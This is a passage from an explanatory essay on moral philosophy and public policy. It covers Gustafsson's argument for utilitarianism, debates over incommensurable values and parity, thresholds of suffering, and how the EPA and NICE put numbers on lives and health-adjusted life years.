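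Another option is to give up part of Harsanyi's conclusion, as *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009) does. Its observer treats the imaginary lottery over who to be differently from the real lotteries people face in life. This leaves room for fair chances and different attitudes to risk, but it leads to a generalized utilitarianism instead of Harsanyi's simple average.

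### Swapping places

Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, does without gambles and argues directly about well-being. He is answering critics who accept that it can be better to save more people but object to justifying this by comparing one group's combined losses with another's. His argument uses four principles:

- *Pairwise Anonymity*: if two people swap levels of well-being and nothing else changes, the new outcome is exactly as good as the old one.
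- *Dominance*: the Pareto criterion, applied to outcomes in which the same people exist.
- *Transitivity*: the condition we used for rods, with "at least as good as" in place of "at least as long as".
- *Supervenience on Individual Stakes*: if everyone would gain or lose the same amount in one choice as in another, then the two outcomes in the first choice are equally good exactly when the two outcomes in the second are.

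The first three are enough when the benefits are equal. Suppose we can save Ann, or both Bob and Chloe, and being saved is worth 4 to each. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Ann, since Ann and Bob just swap levels. Saving Chloe as well is better still. So saving Bob and Chloe is better than saving Ann, and we can show this without combining their benefits.

These principles don't settle what to do if Ann would gain 4 while Bob and Chloe would gain only 3 each. Suppose a rule favours the outcome whose best-off person is better off, and compares the next best-off people, and so on down, only to break ties. This rule satisfies all three principles and helps Ann. Gustafsson therefore needs the principle about stakes. The argument goes through three intermediate outcomes.

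| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| T | 0 | 3 | 3 |

1. R and S are equally good, because Ann and Bob swap levels.
2. In P, Ann has 2 more than in Q, Bob has 2 less, and Chloe has the same. The differences between R and S are identical. So P and Q are equally good too.
3. Q and S are equally good, because Ann and Chloe swap levels.
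4. T is better than S, because Bob and Chloe are better off and Ann is no worse off.
5. By transitivity, T is better than P.

The same method applies to the outcomes that tied under square-root utility, 9 and 1 versus 4 and 4. Moving Ann and Bob from 9 and 1 to 5 each takes 4 from Ann and gives 4 to Bob. The stakes are the same as in moving them from 4 and 0 to 0 and 4, which only swaps their positions. So 9 and 1 is exactly as good as 5 and 5, and therefore better than 4 and 4, which is worse for both of them than 5 and 5. Gustafsson proves that, for any finite population of at least two people, his principles hold if and only if outcomes are ranked by total well-being. A weaker form of dominance is enough for the proof, and so is transitivity restricted to outcomes with the same people. Unlike Harsanyi, he doesn't have to assume that we can compare every pair of outcomes.

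The argument still assumes that a lot can be measured. Swaps require comparable levels, and the principle about stakes requires each person's gains and losses to have definite sizes. But the argument doesn't require a real zero or a way of joining lives together. As long as the same people exist in both outcomes, we can read "greater total" as "gains exceed losses". Neither that reading nor the theorem applies to choices that affect how many people there will be.

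Egalitarians, and people who give priority to the worse off, will reject the principle about stakes. They can agree that 4 for Ann and 0 for Bob is exactly as good as 0 for Ann and 4 for Bob, and still think that 5 for each is better than 9 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Ann and Bob stand to gain and lose the same amounts in both cases, but only the second choice affects how unequal they are. Gustafsson concedes that the principle is controversial for this reason. He aims to show that it compares each person's gains and losses separately, not that everyone should accept it. He gives critics who already care about people's levels of well-being, as well as their gains, no reason to change their minds.

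One can reject Pairwise Anonymity by giving extra weight to friends and family. One can also hold that saving Ann and saving Bob are incommensurable. Gustafsson acknowledges that this view is just as impartial as calling them equally good, since it favours neither person.

A critic who accepts both of those principles may still reject transitivity. Gustafsson adapts a rule from Parfit that compares two outcomes by the most that any one person would lose if we chose each of them. The outcome with the smaller maximum loss is better. By this rule, P and Q are equally good, since the largest loss is 2 whichever we choose, and so are Q and S. T is better than S, because nobody loses anything by moving from S to T. But P is better than T, because Ann would lose 4 if we chose T, and nobody would lose more than 3 if we chose P. The rule is consistent with each of the first four steps of the argument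 but not the last. A person who judges every choice by its largest individual loss can therefore resist the argument, but has to accept that P is better than T even though T is better than S, S is exactly as good as Q, and Q is exactly as good as P.

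## Can unlike values be weighed on one scale?

Gustafsson's argument assumes that each person's gains and losses have definite sizes. But Ann cares about things as different as happiness, liberty, knowledge and friendship. Suppose a job in another city would teach her a great deal but take her away from her friends. To say how much better or worse off the move would make her, we have to weigh the knowledge against the friendships. In this section, the numbers represent how good an option is overall.

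### Units, comparisons and trades

Someone who says you can't put a price on friendship might mean that friendship and money have no common unit, that nobody can compare them, or that it would be wrong to trade one for the other.

Two things can lack a common unit and still be comparable. Ann may be certain that her oldest friendship is worth more to her than a box of chocolates without thinking it is worth any particular number of boxes. Some legal theorists have argued that because money cannot measure the merits of a pristine beach or a loving relationship, cost-benefit analysis is the wrong way to value them. The philosopher Ruth Chang replies in *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997) that weighing costs against benefits requires comparing them, but not measuring them precisely in one unit. Comparison alone may be enough for choosing between two plans for one beach, but an agency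 that wants to add up the benefits of fifty projects still needs a common unit.

We also have to say in what respect we are comparing things. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes, but only because neither has a taste. If one act promotes liberty and another equality, it may be hard to say which is better overall but easy to say which does more for liberty.

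Joseph Raz thought that refusing to compare certain relationships with money is part of having them. If somebody offers you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you will probably be indignant. Raz held that people are capable of this kind of companionship only if they believe that it can't be compared with money. He did not mean that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason. He thought that such a person has simply chosen a different kind of life, which may be fulfilling but has no room for real companionship.

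Chang thinks cases like this are better understood as comparisons between a higher good and a lower one. On her view, we can be indignant because we have compared the two and found the offer absurd. Raz's argument also concerns what friends and spouses have to believe, but a belief can be necessary for a friendship without being true.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that some comparisons have no point. She held that calling something good means roughly that it is rational to value it, and that a comparison with no practical purpose is neither true nor false. She thought it would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying" to rank every work of art by its aesthetic value. And if you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she thought you would ask what you owe to each of them, not which is worth more. Chang answers that comparisons like these do sometimes have a point,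 as when a museum can afford only one painting and has to choose. The person with the dying mother also has to choose, and would still be making a comparison if they judged the duty to the mother stronger than the duty to the friend.

In "The diversity of goods", Charles Taylor objects to a single scale because people regard some ways of living, such as a life of integrity or charity, as higher than others, and think they ought to want them even when they don't. A scale of how strongly people desire things leaves this out. But someone who calls one good higher than another has already compared them, so Taylor's point is a stronger objection to a common unit than to comparison.

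In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, which contains Taylor's essay, Sen and Williams (1982) add that nobody has shown why a rational person must decide everything by one criterion. They think the demand for a single criterion is more plausible for public decisions, because a large, open society needs general rules that officials can explain.

### Two careers

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas" (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Like Raz, we have been calling two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

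In an example from Raz, Ann could succeed as a clarinettist or as a lawyer, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, a clarinet career that paid $10 more a year would be better than the legal career, because anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. Most people don't think an extra $10 would make the clarinet career better. If they are right, the careers are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable. Chang calls this the *small-improvement argument*. It is valid as long as "at least as good as" is transitive, so the dispute is about its premises and what the conclusion means.

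Raz took the conclusion to mean that the careers cannot be compared. Ann has good reasons for either and can rationally choose whichever she likes.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but thinks they may be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being *on a par*. Her main example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a dreadful one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks one small difference of a single kind can't make comparable things incomparable. If she is right, Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

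Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Someone could similarly reason that losing one hair never makes a person bald, and conclude that a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang knew of this danger, but if "comparable" has borderline cases, a series of tiny steps is a poor way to show where it applies.

Broome thinks vagueness also explains the career example. Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the clarinet career is better than the legal one, worse, or equally good. Raz holds that all three claims are false, whereas Broome holds that none is definitely true and that a small raise wouldn't change this.

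Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Suppose we keep the law career fixed and slowly raise the clarinettist's pay. At first the law is better, and eventually the clarinet is. If the careers are incommensurable in between, that zone has an upper edge, which should be blurred because "better" is vague. At a point on the edge, the law is not better, but it isn't definitely false that the clarinet is. Broome's *collapsing principle* implies that the clarinet is then better. So the point isn't on a blurred edge, and the zone would need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe.

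Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, agree with Broome's conclusion but reject the collapsing principle. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, at a moment when it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the statue is lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. Both could be true only if just part of the crown belonged to the statue, which is plainly not the case.

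The simplest explanation is that one career is better for Ann but she can't tell which, perhaps because she doesn't know whether she would enjoy working in an office. That is surely true of many real choices. But suppose she knew exactly how both careers would go and still couldn't rank them. Anyone who still blames ignorance must say that there is an exact salary at which the clarinet career becomes better than the legal one, and that no further facts about the two careers would tell her what it is.

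### Is there always an answer?

Dorr and colleagues argue that whenever two things can both be assessed for some quality, either one has more of it or they have it equally. Their evidence comes from how comparative words work. If Ann's essay isn't as good as Bob's, it seems to follow that Bob's is better. That inference would fail if the essays were incommensurable, because Ann's would not be as good as Bob's, yet Bob's would not be better. The inference seems just as secure for "funny", "beautiful" and other words that combine several standards.

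They also argue against incommensurability using a series of clarinet careers in which the pay rises by $10 at a time. The first isn't a good career and the last is, so somewhere in the series a $10 raise takes us from a career that isn't good to one that is. If small improvements so often fail to settle comparisons, there should be a law career that is incommensurable with both of these. But that law career is either good or not good. If it is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't. If it is not good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, we can rank it against one of the two, so it isn't incommensurable with both.

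An opponent could say that two careers are never incommensurable when one is good and the other isn't. But we can repeat the argument for "very good" and "extremely good", and it would be strange if no incommensurable careers fell on opposite sides of those lines either. The opponent could instead deny that a good career is always better than one that isn't good, which Dorr and colleagues find absurd.

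Dorr and colleagues suspect that many people accept the small-improvement argument because, when they say neither career is better, they mean that neither is definitely better. We might similarly say of a borderline case that he isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either. We also use "equally good" loosely. If a hiring committee calls two CVs equally good, it would be pedantic to object that one more course taught would have put one candidate ahead.

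These arguments count against incommensurability, but comparability has difficulties too. It implies that one more cent of salary can make the clarinet career better than the legal one. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is no stranger than one cent making the difference between a good career and one that isn't good. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from comparability, and grant that people who reject those conclusions may count them as reasons against comparability.

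Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, their argument does little to support adding values together. The principle they defend covers "more handsome" as well as "taller", so it doesn't answer de Jasay's doubts about facts and tastes. Their argument implies that either one of the careers is better or the two are equally good, but the researchers think it can be indeterminate which of these is true. Someone who wants to assign each career a number therefore still doesn't know which number to use.

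### Using several scales at once

We can't represent an incomplete ranking by giving each option a single number. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz points out that incommensurable options may still have a more complicated numerical representation. For example, we could give each option a list of numbers.

Suppose we rate careers from 0 to 10 for fulfilment and for security. We can't say exactly how much each matters, but we agree that fulfilment should make up between 40% and 60% of the score and security the rest. Each percentage in that range gives a different scale. We then call one career better than another only if it scores higher on every scale.

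| Career | Fulfilment | Security | Score if fulfilment counts for 40% | Score if fulfilment counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Clarinet with a raise | 8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Law | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Office job | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

We only need to check the two ends of the range, because the scores change in a straight line between them. The raise makes the clarinet career better on every scale. The law scores higher than both clarinet careers at one end and lower at the other, so the method doesn't rank it against either. But it ranks the clarinet above the office job, even though the office job is more secure. A raise that lifted the clarinettist's security above about 5.3 would make the clarinet better than the law on every scale.

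Sen used the same method to compare people when the exchange rate between them was known only roughly, and here too someone has to justify the limits. Supporters of parity and supporters of vagueness can both use the table, but they interpret it differently. Rabinowicz has proposed that two options are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one, so the scales could represent the different preferences a rational person may have. For Broome, each scale would be one way of making "better" precise. On every scale, one of the two careers is better or they are equal, so he can accept that one of these is true without accepting any particular ranking.

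An incomplete ranking also causes trouble when people make several choices in a row. Sen held that choosing an option is justified as long as no available option is better. By this standard, Ann could leave her better-paid clarinet career for the law, and later leave the law for the clarinet career without the raise. Neither move is to a worse option, but she ends up in the same job on less pay. Broome thinks this is reasonable if she has repudiated her earlier choice, and puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once. Chang thinks Ann can create a new reason to stay with one of two careers that are on a par by committing herself to it.

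The philosopher Caspar Hare found a puzzle about risk. Suppose a raise would also lift the lawyer's security to 8.5, which gives scores of 6.7 and 5.8. A coin will decide Ann's career under one of two plans:

| | Heads | Tails | Average score at 40% | Average score at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Clarinet with a raise | Law with a raise | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Plan Y | Law | Clarinet | 6.0 | 6.0 |

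Plan X has a higher average on every scale, and Hare thinks she should choose it because it guarantees her a raise. But whichever way the coin lands, the career she gets from plan X is not better than the one she would have got from plan Y. Philosophers still disagree about whether she has a reason to prefer plan X, and if we compare averages on every scale, we take Hare's side.

### What no quantity can outweigh

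Some people think that certain goods or harms outweigh any amount of lesser ones. Griffin distinguished two forms of this idea. In the stronger form, one value *trumps* another, meaning that any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. The weaker form, which he called *discontinuity*, requires only that enough of the first value is better than any amount of the second.

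Neither form implies that anything is incommensurable. We could describe each outcome by two numbers, its hours of agony and its hours of happiness. Adding (1, 50) to (0, 30) gives (1, 80). If agony has absolute priority, the outcome with less agony is always better, and happiness only breaks ties. So (0, 1) is better than (1, 1,000,000). This ranking is complete and lets us add outcomes, but it violates the Archimedean axiom, so single numbers can't represent it the way they represent the lengths of rods.

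The main objection uses a sequence of small steps. Suppose an hour of agony is worse than any number of hours of mild headache, and that a series of pains runs from the agony to the headache, each slightly milder than the one before. It seems that any amount of one pain is less bad than a thousand times as much of the next. If there are twenty steps, then an hour of agony is less bad than 10^60 hours of mild headache. We can avoid this conclusion and keep transitivity only by saying that, somewhere in the series, some amount of one pain is at least as bad as any amount of a barely milder one.

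Parfit looked for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion about populations. He thought comparisons between things of different quality are often imprecise, even for someone who knows all the facts. In such cases, "not better than" isn't transitive. In the table of careers, the clarinet with a raise is not better than the law, and the law is not better than the clarinet without the raise. But the clarinet is better with the raise than without it. Similarly, each population in a series might be no better than the next, which is much larger and slightly less happy, although the first is better than the last.

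Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that Parfit's appeal to imprecision doesn't go far enough. A life of ecstasy that lasted only a minute would be barely worth living because it is short, not because it is dull. If the lives in a series differ only in length, nothing makes the comparisons imprecise, so Parfit must accept that enough one-minute lives would be better than many long and excellent ones. Parfit thought this less repugnant than the original conclusion, but Fanciullo argues that a revised version of the example leads to a conclusion nearly identical to the original.

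Another difficulty is that Parfit's solution works only if enlarging the larger population never makes it better than its neighbour. With careers, a big enough raise does make one better than the other. Chang admits that parity doesn't usually hold under unlimited increases of this kind, though she thinks it might in a series of populations. A defender of this solution has to explain why populations should differ from careers in this way.

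In 2025, utilitarians argued about whether enough happiness can always offset extreme suffering. One participant pointed out that adding up well-being doesn't commit anyone to thinking it can, since well-being could be represented by pairs of numbers, which can also be added. They then proposed a test like C. I. Lewis's, in which you imagine living every life yourself, knowing exactly how each would feel and caring only about that. If no amount of happiness afterwards would make you accept seventy years of the worst possible torture, you have a reason to think that some suffering is too bad to offset. On this view, the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches a threshold, and beyond the threshold no amount is enough.

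Critics replied with a version of the sequence argument. Suppose one world contains suffering just below the threshold and enough happiness to offset it. Another contains suffering just above the threshold and a billion times as much happiness. On this view, the first world is better, although its suffering is only slightly milder. It would also be better to shorten seventy years of torture by an hour, even if a trillion otherwise happy people must then live in misery just below the threshold. The view's defender suggested that suffering above the threshold may feel completely different from suffering below it, but conceded that these cases had made the view seem less likely to be true.

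The threshold also has odd consequences for everyday decisions. Its defender accepted that any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering takes priority, however tiny. When Ann chooses an ice cream, she would therefore have to work out which flavour carries the smaller risk of extreme suffering before asking which tastes better.

One critic suggested that a second of the worst kind of headache might be offset only by trillions upon trillions of years of bliss. Such a large but finite ratio would have almost the same practical consequences as a threshold, without the theoretical problems. Refusing the seventy years of torture doesn't show that the suggestion is wrong, because nobody can imagine trillions of years clearly enough to tell an enormous ratio from an infinite one.

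## Can a human life be given a number?

Governments have to decide how much to spend on safer roads, cleaner air and new medicines, and some use explicit figures to do it, although many people would say that no amount of money can outweigh a human life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a standard figure of $10.7 million, in 2022 dollars, for each death prevented. England's health service will usually pay £25,000 to £35,000 for a medicine that adds the equivalent of one year in full health.

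### A hundred dollars each

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of frequently asked questions, explains the American figure with an example. Suppose we ask 100,000 people what they would pay to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000 = $10 million, and we would expect one fewer death among them that year. Economists call the $10 million the *value of a statistical life*. We can also get it from the average answer alone, by dividing the payment by the reduction in risk:

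$100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10,000,000.

This figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. Ann may pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk without being able to pay $10 million to escape certain death, and she would not agree to die for $10 million. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, say that the figure is "emphatically not the value of a human life".

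The EPA has proposed dropping the term "value of a statistical life" because it sounds like a demand to choose between money and a person's life. It would instead report the dollar value of a one-in-a-million reduction in a person's risk of death, so $10 million would become $10. Only the notation would change, and a policy's total benefits would stay the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued for this approach in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". He observed that people will send money for a named little girl's operation, but hardly react to news that underfunded hospitals will let slightly more patients die. Schelling thought we could value the second kind of loss by asking what a lower risk is worth to the people who face it. They would be buying safety for themselves, as they do when they buy a smoke detector.

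Most estimates come from wages. If workers earn $1,000 a year more in jobs that carry an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and the jobs are otherwise alike, they accept the added risk at a rate of $10 million per expected death. But workers who don't know how dangerous a job is, or who have no other offer, reveal little about how much they value their safety.

The 26 estimates behind the EPA's figure range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million (EPA, 2024). One wage study contributed both the $1.3 million estimate, for the United States, and a $17 million estimate for Japan. All 26 date from 1974 to 1991, and the EPA concedes that they may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes to risk.

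Richer people can generally pay more to avoid a risk. If the EPA valued each neighbourhood's air by what its residents would pay, preventing a death in a wealthy suburb would count for more than preventing one in a poor town. The agency avoids this by using one figure for everybody, whatever their age, income or health. Its scientific advisers supported raising the figure as the country gets richer, but not adjusting it for differences in income between people. The figure is an average of what people will pay for safety, but applying it equally to everyone is a moral decision that the wage data don't require.

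### Clean air without a dollar value

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, the pollutants that had accounted for most of the benefits of many air regulations. In its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the agency said the old estimates gave the public a "false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). Analysts had often used a national average value for each ton of pollution, although the harm depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. The EPA also considers the effects of low concentrations especially uncertain. It will continue to estimate emissions, and plans to return to dollar values when it trusts its models. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson insisted that the agency still considers and values people's health.

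The turbine analysis, for example, estimates that the rule will save companies between $34 million and $87 million, but it gives the effect on nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, only in tons. The more high-efficiency turbines companies build under the rule, the more they save on fuel and the more nitrogen oxides they emit. Readers can't tell from the analysis whether the savings are worth the added emissions.

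Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA's earlier analyses already included ranges and probabilities, and that scientific panels had reviewed the methods for decades. When the agency tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, for example, it predicted up to 4,500 fewer early deaths in 2032 and net health benefits of up to $46 billion. They add that the EPA still reports the costs of regulation in dollars, though these are uncertain too. They expect the agency to issue rules that are too weak if it puts a dollar value only on the costs. Economists outside the agency still estimate the harm from pollution in dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, puts the harm from dirtier air after the repeal of standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

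This dispute is mostly about how well we can estimate the number of deaths. The EPA has not declared that lives are beyond price, and its FAQ page, updated the same month, still recommends a standard dollar figure for deaths prevented. Uncertainty about the number of deaths is a good reason to give a wide range. But if the agency leaves the dollar value blank, anyone adding up the totals will count the deaths as zero.

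### Ten years at 0.7

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. It counts years of life, adjusted for health, in units called *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). A year in full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs.

To find the weights, researchers ask patients to rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety on a five-point scale. A formula then converts the answers into a single number, which NICE calls a utility value. This section uses *utility* only in that sense. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, researchers derive the formula by asking the general public how good or bad different states of health would be. One common method is the *time trade-off*, in which interviewers ask how many years in full health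 would be as good as ten years in some worse state. If the answer is seven, the state gets a weight of 0.7.

People judge some health states to be worse than being dead. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* gives the worst state a weight of −0.57, so keeping somebody alive in it for a year counts as a loss.

The multiplication assumes that every year in the same state is worth the same amount, as we did when adding up stretches of a life. But someone with ten years left might give up three to avoid pain, yet refuse to give up any if they had only two left. NICE also counts a year in full health as equally good for everyone. It makes this comparison between people by stipulation, much as List suggested.

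Suppose a patient would live for three years with a quality of life of 0.5 on the current treatment (1.5 QALYs), and for five years at 0.7 on a new medicine (3.5 QALYs). If the new medicine costs £64,000 more, the health service pays £32,000 for each of the two QALYs gained. That is above NICE's usual range of £20,000 to £30,000 before April 2026, but within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that replaced it. NICE expects the increase to lead to three to five more approvals a year, on top of the present 70 or so.

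In August 2026 NICE also adopted new health weights (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The old weights reflected what people told researchers in the early 1990s. The new ones are higher on average and closer together. The table uses invented weights to show the effect on two treatments that cost £60,000 each. The weight for moderate problems rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the weight for mild problems rises from 0.7 to 0.78.

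| Treatment | QALYs, old weights | QALYs, new weights | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns moderate problems into mild ones for 10 years | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.13 = 1.3 | Rises from £30,000 to £46,000 |
| Adds 4 years of life with moderate problems | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 0.65 = 2.6 | Falls from £30,000 to £23,000 |

The first treatment now looks too expensive and the second looks like a bargain, though neither has changed. NICE reports that, in one analysis, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for real medicines that improve health without lengthening life. Lamb, writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, warns that some patients could lose access to medicines.

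### Are disabled people's years worth less?

Suppose Ann has a disability with a weight of 0.7 and Bob has none. Each will die without a treatment that would give them ten more years. Treating Ann produces 7 QALYs and treating Bob produces 10, so a hospital that can treat only one of them and wants to maximize QALYs will choose Bob. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because Ann already has the disability and the hospital then gives her lower priority for life-saving treatment because of it.

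Defenders of QALYs answer that NICE evaluates treatments and does not rank patients, so it would never compare Ann with Bob. But a medicine that prolongs the lives of people with Ann's condition still yields fewer QALYs than one that adds as many years to the lives of people like Bob. If both cost the same, NICE may reject the first and approve the second.

Another reply is that the weights are wrong. Many disabled people rate their own lives higher than outsiders do, so perhaps we should ask them instead of the general public. If Ann's weight goes up to 0.9, her ten years count as 9 QALYs, but curing her disability for those ten years would gain only 1 QALY instead of 3. A higher weight makes extending a disabled person's life count for more and treating the disability count for less. NICE's new weights had both effects, as the table shows.

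We could also count every added year as 1, whatever the patient's health. Ann and Bob would then tie at ten. But a medicine that gave Ann ten years in full health would score no higher than one that gave her ten years in her present condition, although she would presumably prefer the first. The remaining option is to keep the weights as a measure of health and stop treating the largest total as the only goal. We could then agree that Bob would gain more QALYs and still give Ann an equal chance of treatment.

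The EPA avoids the problem by counting lives instead of years. If a regulation saves a 30-year-old with fifty years to live and an 80-year-old with five, both count the same. With QALYs, the 30-year-old counts ten times as much if they are equally healthy. The EPA's guidelines mention a worry that adjusting for age or health would justify protecting some people less than others. The advantage of NICE's method is that it distinguishes between fifty years and five, which most people would care about if the years were their own.

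### Dignity and price

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but persons have dignity, so nothing can replace them.

Kant claims that persons don't belong on the scale of prices at all, which is different from saying that their price is infinite. If a person's price were infinite, the smallest reduction in anyone's risk would be worth all the money in the world, and two deaths would be no worse than one, because twice infinity is still infinity. A road authority can accept Kant's claim and still decide against a barrier that costs $50 million, since it need not think that the money saved makes up for a driver's death. A Kantian has more to object to when an agency subtracts the deaths from the savings and calls the remainder a net benefit. The agency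 can reply that it is only recording which policy it judges better overall.

Kant also argued, very briefly, that persons have incomparable worth because they make the moral law that determines the worth of everything else. Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, thinks the conclusion doesn't follow as it stands and offers an argument to fill the gap:

1. If we compare the value of two things, we commit ourselves to views about when we would exchange one for the other. Someone who calls myrrh ten times as valuable as frankincense, but steals only the frankincense, seems insincere or irrational.
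2. To consider exchanging something, we have to treat it as possible that we end up without it.
3. Some activities depend on particular people. You and I can each go sailing with others, but *our* sail can't happen without you. Walden calls such activities *rigid*.
4. When we deliberate about our sail, we therefore assume that you are taking part.
5. We can't assume this and also treat your absence as possible. It makes no sense to ask whether Captain Bligh would be better for our sail than you.
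6. Moral reasoning is a rigid activity too, because it concerns what particular people can hold us accountable for. If Helen wants to borrow Greg's car without asking, she has to consider what Greg could demand of her, and nobody else can stand in for him.
7. Sound moral reasoning therefore can't rely on comparing the value of a person with the value of anything else.

Besides excluding prices, Walden's view means we couldn't defend the EPA's single figure by saying that everyone's life is equally valuable, because that is a comparison too. He claims that such comparisons have no place in moral reasoning, not that they are false. He also doesn't rule out any particular action or procedure, since there may be another way to justify it.

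The fifth step is the most doubtful. Walden imagines a crew who ask what they should do if a sick shipmate, Long John, dies on the voyage. He says they are deliberating about a different voyage with one sailor fewer. But if Helen is deciding whether to rescue Greg, she has to consider the possibility that he dies. If this takes her outside moral reasoning, nobody can reason morally about rescuing anyone. If it doesn't, then Greg can take part in her reasoning now even though he may be dead tomorrow, and the conflict disappears. Walden could say that considering Greg's death is different from considering what one would exchange for his life. But then the trouble comes from the exchange and not from his possible absence, and we need a separate argument for that.

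The conclusion also doesn't apply directly to the EPA's figure, which is used to compare money with small risks, not with persons. Walden suggests that if persons are incomparable, their claims to our help probably are too. That would be a more serious problem for public agencies, but he doesn't develop the point.

### Before anyone knows who will die

John Broome raised a different objection in 1978. Suppose a project will kill one of 100,000 people, but nobody knows which one, and each of them would accept $100 to run the risk. The total compensation is $10 million. If the project is worth $15 million to everyone else, it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the people who gain could compensate those at risk in full and have $5 million left.

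Suppose we then learn that the victim will be Bob. No sum would persuade him to accept certain death, so the project fails the test however much it is worth. Yet the project is the same and causes the same death. Broome thought that not knowing the victim's name could not make the loss acceptable, since we knew from the start that someone would die.

One reply is that knowing the name does matter morally. Before we know who will die, each person faces a small risk that they might reasonably accept for some benefit, as Ann does when she drives to a concert. Once we know it is Bob, we would be killing him for the benefit of others. This is a good reply if people share the benefits and agree to the risk. But the EPA relies on Kaldor and Hicks's test, and in practice nobody receives $100. The egalitarian's objection to Harsanyi's coin toss also applies here, since somebody is certain to lose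 everything.

But Bob's refusal does not show that his death is infinitely bad. He refuses partly because money would be of little use to him when he is dead, and he might still give his life to save his daughter. He might also pay everything he owns to stay alive, which is very little if he is poor. Neither his refusal nor the amount he would pay measures how bad his death would be. Broome's argument is therefore stronger against valuing deaths in money than against weighing them at all. In a later book, *Weighing Lives* (2004), he worked out in detail how to weigh them.

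### Every budget implies a figure

People who refuse to set a figure still have to choose what to fund. Suppose a road authority builds one barrier for $4 million and rejects another that costs $20 million, and each would prevent one death and have no other effect. The authority has acted as if preventing a death were worth at least $4 million and less than $20 million, even if nobody there discussed it. The same applies to the EPA, which has decided to stop using dollar values but still has to approve or reject rules that trade pollution for savings.

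An explicit figure can also save lives. If one department spends $20 million to prevent one death while another rejects measures that would each prevent a death for $2 million, moving the money could prevent ten deaths instead of one. Someone who thinks every life is beyond price has as much reason as anyone to want the money moved.

But a choice that implies a figure doesn't show that the figure is right. In April 2026 the bottom of NICE's threshold range rose by 25% and the top by 17%. The government chose the new range partly to support the pharmaceutical industry, not because anyone had discovered that a year of healthy life was worth more. Pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point* (2025) links the change to a tariff deal with the United States. NICE's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) says that the government decides how much to spend on health and that the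 thresholds are "the manifestation of that choice".

It also doesn't follow that every decision should use the same figure. NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for ultra-rare diseases, and explains that medicines for so few patients are hard to develop and test. It doesn't suggest that a year of these patients' lives is worth more. A government might spend $50 million to rescue one trapped miner after refusing to spend $20 million on ventilation that would have prevented one death. We can't tell from the amounts whether this is inconsistent or whether the government has a special duty to people who are already in danger.

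It also matters who pays and who is at risk. A road authority that spends drivers' taxes on drivers' safety can appeal to what those drivers would pay for it. But if a factory's smoke drifts over a town, the residents could accept the $10 million figure and still object to risking their lives so that the factory's customers can have lower prices.

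## Can justice be measured?

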